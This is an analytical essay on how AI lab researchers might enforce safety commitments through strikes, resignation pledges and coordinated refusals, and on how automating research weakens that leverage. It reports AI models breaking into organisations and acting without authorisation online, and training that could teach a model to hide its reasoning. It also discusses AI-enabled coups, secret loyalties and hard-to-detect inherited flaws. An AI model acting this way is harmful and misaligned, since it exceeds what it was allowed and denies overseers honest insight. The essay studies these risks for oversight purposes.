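The April freeze had an internal technical cause. Anthropic's checks could not keep up with the number of new reinforcement learning tasks, and staff discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's private reasoning, which might teach it to hide what it was thinking. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use as faulty. They influenced the company by doing their ordinary jobs, and it stopped to fix the faults they found without anyone having to protest.

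Security incidents best explain the summer pauses. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, Anthropic examined about 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 4 August the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic told Axios that the training pauses gave it time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments where it runs models.

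OpenAI is a useful comparison because it did much the same thing with different leaders and staff. It paused some training for two weeks after its own incident (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Anthropic halted its outside tests five days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, so the published letter can't have caused that step. The letter could have influenced the later training pause, but the incidents are enough to explain it.

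The September essay is harder to attribute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

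Coxon had resigned four days earlier, and Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* presents the essay as following the alarm among Anthropic's researchers. But Anthropic had already said on 31 August that it would explain "in the coming weeks" how it meant to contribute to pacing, and that it planned an independent review with METR. Coxon probably didn't cause the essay, though he may have hurried it or sharpened its wording. Alberto claims more modestly in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Coxon helped prepare a receptive audience.

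Politicians were also pressing the companies. By 10 August, members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026), published on 3 September, called the incidents "a warning shot". But no regulator is known to have ordered Anthropic to slow down, and President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal. The prospect of new laws explains the essays better than it explains the pauses, since a company that expects regulation has good reason to propose its own version. Amodei's second essay outlines five principles for a law.

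Some people suspected that Anthropic was promoting its stock market listing, for which it had confidentially submitted a draft filing before the September essay (Outlook India, *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). However, Anthropic announced its most expensive step, the six-week delay, 11 days after its shares began trading, and the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement (WPXI). This is weak evidence, because other news may have moved the price. But if investors don't punish caution, leaders gain less by breaking a safety commitment than they might think.

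Amodei's own beliefs are the simplest explanation for the November steps. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. The Axios report didn't prompt it either, because when Axios published it, the company had already delayed pre-training for a recent model, presumably the same one (Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*). But the staff who spoke to Axios had probably been making the same arguments inside Anthropic for some time, and outsiders would not know if Amodei had privately accepted them. There is slightly better evidence that staff influenced OpenAI. According to KTVU, the company halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of concerns its researchers had raised.

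Amodei thinks researchers can influence AI companies through their choice of employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. If he is right about his rivals, Anthropic should also expect to lose recruits when it drops such a practice. That would give its leaders a reason to keep their commitments even if nobody resigned, although the loss would be gradual and easy to overlook when a rival is about to release a better model.

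### Strikes and employee organisations

In November Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that researchers who stay at AI companies should organise. He doesn't think they need a formal union, which would have to win a vote of the workforce or the employer's recognition. A few colleagues could instead form a "research council" and make demands together. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff already helps employees who are interested in organising.

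Alexander suggests that such a group could help leaders as well as oppose them. Companies find it hard to make believable promises because nobody inside can enforce them. If a staff group were ready to investigate and protest a broken promise, outsiders would have more reason to trust the promise. For example, the group could set a date by which a company must have its embedded evaluators in place. Anthropic's founders might welcome such a group if they mean to keep their commitments.

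A strike would also cost staff much less than resigning. The researcher with $29.6 million in unvested shares would forfeit them all by resigning. A two-week strike would cost that researcher two weeks' pay and, if Anthropic suspended vesting, would delay about $600,000 of shares. Staff can end a strike when they win, and strike again if the company breaks its promises.

The company would lose less too. If a walkout would cost it $20 billion and a short strike $2 billion, the strike could not deter a breach worth $5 billion to the company, even if leaders were certain that staff would strike. It could deter a breach worth $500 million if leaders thought the chance of a strike was above 25%. Short strikes are therefore best suited to deterring small breaches, including the gradual revisions that are hardly worth resigning over.

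The main American law protecting staff who organise is the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. It covers most private-sector employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", known as concerted activity, whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers who had walked out of a freezing machine shop. But the law excludes supervisors and managers, so a researcher who leads a team may have no protection.

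The demand also has to concern the employees' interests as employees. Alexander suggests several safety demands that might qualify, including protection for whistleblowers, staffing of safety teams, and limits on automating researchers' own jobs. A strike over the most important demand, to stop a model that might kill everyone, probably would not qualify, because the danger is not specific to the workplace.

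Even when a strike is protected, employers can legally permanently replace people who strike over ordinary workplace demands, though they must generally offer them suitable vacancies later. The law also usually doesn't protect employees who refuse one task while continuing with the rest of their work, so it may not protect a researcher who refuses only to help with one dangerous design.

Alexander replies that researchers hardly need the law, because a company could not replace dozens of them and would look terrible if it tried. This is persuasive for a large group that includes the people who train the models, but much less so for a small group of safety researchers. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October despite the predictable bad publicity.

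### Refusing together across companies

Alexander's most original proposal is for staff at rival companies to refuse the same work. His example is the looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers of a model repeatedly, which means people can read less of its reasoning. Suppose OpenAI's leaders order staff to build one on the grounds that Anthropic will otherwise do it first. The staff could ask colleagues at Anthropic whether they would strike if their own company built it. If they would, both groups can refuse, and neither company has to worry about losing to the other.

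This works differently from a larger walkout because it reduces what leaders gain by breaking a commitment. In the earlier example, deterring a breach worth $5 billion took a 25% chance of a walkout costing $20 billion. If most of the $5 billion comes from getting ahead of one rival, and that rival's staff have also refused, the gain might fall to $1 billion. A 5% chance of the same walkout would then be enough.

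Staff may also be freer than their employers to make such agreements. Amodei has said that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, and American competition law generally gives unions more room to cooperate than it gives companies. But in 1945 the Supreme Court ruled that unions lose their exemption from that law when they join with businesses to restrain competition. Alexander accepts that an arrangement would be on the edge of legality if executives had quietly encouraged it, and that a recognised union would have more protection than an informal group.

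Each group would also have to know that the other was keeping to the agreement. Without revealing confidential research, OpenAI's staff could not easily prove to Anthropic's staff that nobody was building the design. Embedded evaluators at both companies could check instead. Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek might still build it, so the agreement would delay the design for less time if those companies were close behind.

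### Pledges to resign

Employees could also promise to leave if enough colleagues do, or if their company breaks a particular commitment. Psst, a nonprofit that gives legal advice to tech workers, can help people who are thinking of leaving consider threatening to quit first. Anthropic's recent promises would make such pledges easier to write. For example, staff could pledge to resign if the company used a new model to improve its successor's capabilities within 14 days of training it. That is much easier to check than whether Anthropic has a "significant" lead over its competitors. But Amodei called the 14-day wait an experiment, so he could end it without breaking a promise.

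Embedded evaluators could also judge whether the breach named in a pledge has happened. Staff could agree in advance to accept the finding, as long as Anthropic let the evaluators share it with them.

A company that learned who had signed the pledge might dismiss them before breaching its commitments. This could break up a pledge with three signatories, but if the signatories were 100 essential researchers, dismissing them would cause the same loss they had threatened.

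### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff won one of the best-known protests of this kind in 2018. The company was helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Google to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June the company told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. A week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

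The signatories were only about 5% of Google's workforce, but the contract was reportedly worth $15 million or less at first, a tiny sum for the company. Google's leaders could give up the contract to avoid even a small chance of losing many engineers. They may have expected much larger military contracts to follow, but those were still uncertain.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion military cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But by December 2022 it was one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Google had evidently become less afraid of angering staff by April 2024, when it fired about 50 employees after protests against its work for the Israeli government. In February 2025 it removed the ban on weapons and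 surveillance from its principles.

So Google kept its decision about one contract, but its general promise lasted less than seven years. The staff who won the promise had no way to enforce it after the protest ended. By early 2026 Google's employees were campaigning again, and they and OpenAI's staff wrote a letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that it grew to nearly a thousand signatures. Meanwhile, Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the terms Anthropic had refused.

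## How much Anthropic still depends on its researchers

By 2024 Google's leaders were much less afraid of protesting staff than in 2018. Anthropic's leaders could lose that fear faster, because they are building systems that do their researchers' work. Today a walkout by the people who train Claude would probably still set the company back by months, but a walkout by its safety staff alone might not delay the next model at all.

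### What Anthropic has told investors about its staff

In its October prospectus, Anthropic called competition for qualified staff "exceptionally intense", as Fore reports in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. It also listed failure to retain key people as a risk, which Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* counts among the more mundane ones. Most technology companies give investors similar warnings, so these show little about Anthropic in particular.

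In another, less standard warning, Anthropic told investors that competition, senior departures or rapid growth could pull it away from its mission, and that this could damage a culture it considers decisive for its success, according to Newmoney.gr. The founders also described the mission as an advantage in attracting talented people. So they have accepted in a legal document that drifting from the mission could harm the business. But they did not tie the harm to any particular promise, and a company can weaken a safety policy while insisting that its mission hasn't changed.

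Growth is already straining Anthropic's culture. The company had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, so at least four in five of them joined after 2024. Most early employees came from the AI safety community. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) cites three former employees and two other people familiar with the company who said that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture.

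Anthropic tries to select for commitment with a "culture interview". According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's 'Mission Vs Profit' Test*, two former employees dispute that the interview includes the widely reported question about Anthropic's shares falling to zero. Some candidates reportedly pay more than $4,000 for private coaching before they apply, so interviewers probably hear many rehearsed answers.

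Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on personnel in the latest quarter, or about $322,000 per employee, and nearly two-thirds of that was stock, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. These figures understate the total because accounting rules kept one large kind of share award out of them until the listing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports the stock pay that Anthropic had promised by June but not yet counted as an expense. It comes to about $5 million for each current employee, and most of it depends on them staying.

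Yet Anthropic could afford to pay much more. Its recorded personnel costs of $4.8 billion over nine months were only about 15% of revenue. Raising them by half would cost roughly $3.2 billion a year, and the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, according to thezvi. After a walkout, the replacements' salaries would do much less damage than the months they needed to learn how Anthropic trains its models, much of which nobody has written down.

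Evidence on retention is thinner. Andrew Benson, who runs a marketplace for private companies' shares, told CNN that very few people leave Anthropic, because they know what they would be giving up, as reported in Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*. He gave no count. His explanation is plausible, since *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) puts the average employee's stake at more than $40 million at the listing price. But people who stay for that reason may leave once they have sold enough shares, so low turnover before the listing is weak evidence of low turnover in 2027.

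Anthropic's job openings give a rough idea of where it wants more people. Around the start of November, it was advertising more than 600 jobs, including about 120 in sales, just over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 50 in security. It was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000. The low number of research jobs could mean that Anthropic needs few more researchers, or that it is very selective.

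### Safety staff and model builders

Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. If every safety researcher resigned and the company gave their computing power to the remaining teams, those teams would have about 6% more, which on this crude measure would slightly speed up the next model. That is consistent with OpenAI's experience in 2024, when it lost perhaps half of its AGI safety researchers and kept growing.

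The measure is crude because safety researchers may need less computing power per person, and because some of their work is necessary for selling a model at all. Anthropic needs people to build the filters that stop Claude from helping with weapons and to write the Risk Reports. Business customers also don't want an agent that deletes their files. Anthropic has warned investors that a serious incident could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. But an incident may never happen, or may happen long after the people who could have prevented it have left, so leaders in a hurry find that risk easy to discount.

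Safety staff may also have become harder to replace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". If that view spreads among young safety researchers, Anthropic will struggle to hire the best of them. This matters to leaders only if they want equally good replacements, and leaders who have just broken a safety commitment may not want them.

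Losing people who train models would hurt Anthropic sooner than losing people who study how to oversee future systems. Suppose 50 of the people who train models left, the next model came out six months late, and Anthropic lost 10% of its revenue to rivals during the delay. At the third quarter's rate, that would be about $3.4 billion in sales. The company's value would probably fall by much more, since investors are paying mainly for future models. The 10% is a guess, but the departure of 50 oversight researchers would not lead to a comparable loss.

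The employees most likely to resign over a broken safety commitment are often the ones Anthropic could most easily do without. Jacob Coxon, a pre-training researcher, was an exception, but he left alone. To be effective, a threat to resign would have to come from a good number of people like him.

If Anthropic trained a model before the promised protection against theft was in place, the company's security engineers would be among the first to know and would have a strong reason to protest. But if they resigned, they would delay that protection further. A strike by the people who build the models would put pressure on the company without adding to the delay.

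### How much of the work Claude does

*When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code accepted into the company's shared codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. According to Mint's account of the prospectus, by September Claude was writing 90% of contributions to the codebase, and the average engineer was contributing 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

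The two September figures seem inconsistent. If people write 10% of an output that has grown 45-fold, each engineer still writes about four and a half times as much code by hand as in 2024, when Claude wrote very little. That is hard to believe when engineers now spend much of their time supervising agents. The figures probably count different things, and the volume of code is a poor measure of useful work because agents can produce a lot of code that nobody needs.

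Writing code is also only part of research. In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to rate Claude's role. It also said that Claude was not fully autonomous on any part of the work it had measured.

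Outsiders cannot check any of these figures. Anthropic published the 26% less than six weeks before its prospectus, when a high number would have impressed investors. It would also have supported the case for regulation that Amodei had made five days earlier. But a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be the result of generous grading.

Independent evidence is more modest. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two cases are very few, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. The original authors may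 also have been hard to please on questions they had already answered themselves. Still, the agents seem to have lacked research judgement rather than technical skill.

These findings are compatible. Claude could lead a quarter of Anthropic's research tasks, most of them well defined, and still be bad at deciding which questions are worth answering. If its share grew by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% in early 2028. Growth could be much faster, since Claude helps to build its successors, or it could stall on the tasks that need the most judgement. Even at 100%, people would still be supervising, unless Anthropic had decided by then that it no longer needed human supervisors.

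Anthropic wants to automate more of its researchers' work. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", so that AI builds better AI, and Anthropic claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. In November Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement. His aim was safety, but a law that kept people involved in building AI would also preserve some of his researchers' bargaining power.

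### Easier to replace, or harder?

Suppose a project used to take 100 days of researchers' time, and Claude now does 90 days of that work almost instantly. People spend the other 10 days choosing the question, noticing when a result looks wrong and deciding what to try next. Anthropic no longer needs most of the people who did the 90 days' work, so its leaders can let them go if they threaten to leave. But if the few people who do the other 10 days' work leave, they stop a whole project that was moving ten times as fast as before.

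As long as automation is incomplete, it can therefore reduce most researchers' leverage while increasing that of a few. Those few would also find it easier to organise, because thirty people who work together can agree on a demand in person, without circulating a letter as a thousand would need to.

Those few might not be able to use their position. Leaders can buy off a small group. A grant of $100 million to each of 30 people would cost $3 billion, which is worth paying if the breach gains the company $5 billion. The leaders would also presumably choose people they trust for such jobs. Several of Anthropic's founders are model builders too, so they could direct Claude themselves for a while. Some of the researchers Claude had displaced would also know enough to step in.

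People may also keep the job of checking Claude's work for longer. According to Nolan's article on the risk factors, Anthropic told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that research. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that models could pass on flaws to their successors that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". A careful company would pay a great deal to keep people who can find such flaws, but a company that was breaking a safety commitment might be relieved to see them go.

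If AI agents do most of the work on each training run, fewer people will be able to see a breach. Dozens of engineers might now notice that a required safeguard is missing. That number could fall to perhaps five, and five people would be much easier to keep quiet than dozens.

### When leaders no longer need people to cooperate

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the general form of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Seizing power has so far required help from many people, including soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do their jobs, that check disappears. The paper describes three ways this could happen: leaders could replace staff with AI loyal only to them, build secret loyalties into systems other people use, or keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves.

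The reasoning about coups also applies to a company that drops a safety promise. Anthropic's leaders currently need hundreds of people to build a model, and any of them can object, work slowly, report a breach to the authorities or leave. Replacing them with AI agents that simply do what the leaders ask would remove most of that resistance.

One objection is that the agents might refuse some requests. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such refusals might help in the extreme cases that worry Davidson and his co-authors, unless the leaders retrain the model first. They would do little to hold Anthropic to the RSP, though. Training a model before a voluntary safeguard is ready may be reckless, but it is usually legal and doesn't look like a seizure of power, so Claude would probably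 do the work.

Another objection is that other companies would still have leverage over Anthropic. Five customers provided a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Newmoney.gr reports. SpaceX, which is due to supply computing for about $3.1 billion a month, can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Any of these companies could do more damage to Anthropic than most groups of researchers could. But they have little commercial reason to care about a missing safeguard unless it endangers them, and their executives won't know about it unless someone inside Anthropic tells them.

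The objection that best fits Anthropic's history is that its staff have hardly ever used this check, so losing it may matter less than it seems. They mostly supported their leaders over the RSP revision. Staff power also does not reliably promote safety, since OpenAI's employees used theirs in 2023 to remove three of the directors who were supposed to restrain the company. That is a fair reason not to idealise researchers. But leaders might behave well partly because they know staff could refuse, in which case the check would be working without anyone using it.

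### How a falling cost changes the threat

In the earlier example, the company gains $5 billion by breaking a commitment. Leaders keep the commitment only if p × C > G, so the chance of a walkout must exceed $5 billion divided by the damage it would do. The table applies this test to two separate groups as Claude takes over more of the research. All the damage figures are invented.

| Research that Claude leads | Damage if most other researchers leave | Chance needed to deter | Damage if the 30 people directing Claude leave | Chance needed to deter |
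|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $20 billion | 25% | $10 billion | 50% |
| Half | $10 billion | 50% | $20 billion | 25% |
| Most | $4 billion | Even certainty is too little | $8 billion | 62.5% |
| Nearly all | $1 billion | Even certainty is too little | $2 billion | Even certainty is too little |

In this example, most researchers lose their power to deter the breach while Claude still needs human direction. For a time, only the 30 have that power, and then they lose it too.

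Automation could also change G. If AI speeds up research, a month's lead over a rival may be worth much more. If G doubled to $10 billion when Claude leads half of the research, the other researchers could no longer deter the breach, and the 30 would need a 50% chance instead of 25%. But Claude might also build the missing safeguard in a few weeks instead of six months. The company would then gain little by going ahead without it, and staff would have less need to threaten to resign.

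Leaders who expect C to fall could also grant whatever staff demand in 2027 and withdraw it in 2029, as Google did with its ban on AI weapons. This makes Scott Alexander's call for researchers to organise more urgent. A promise that only their threat to resign can enforce will last about as long as the company needs them, so they would do better to demand something that Anthropic can't easily take back, such as a contract that guarantees outside evaluators access for years.
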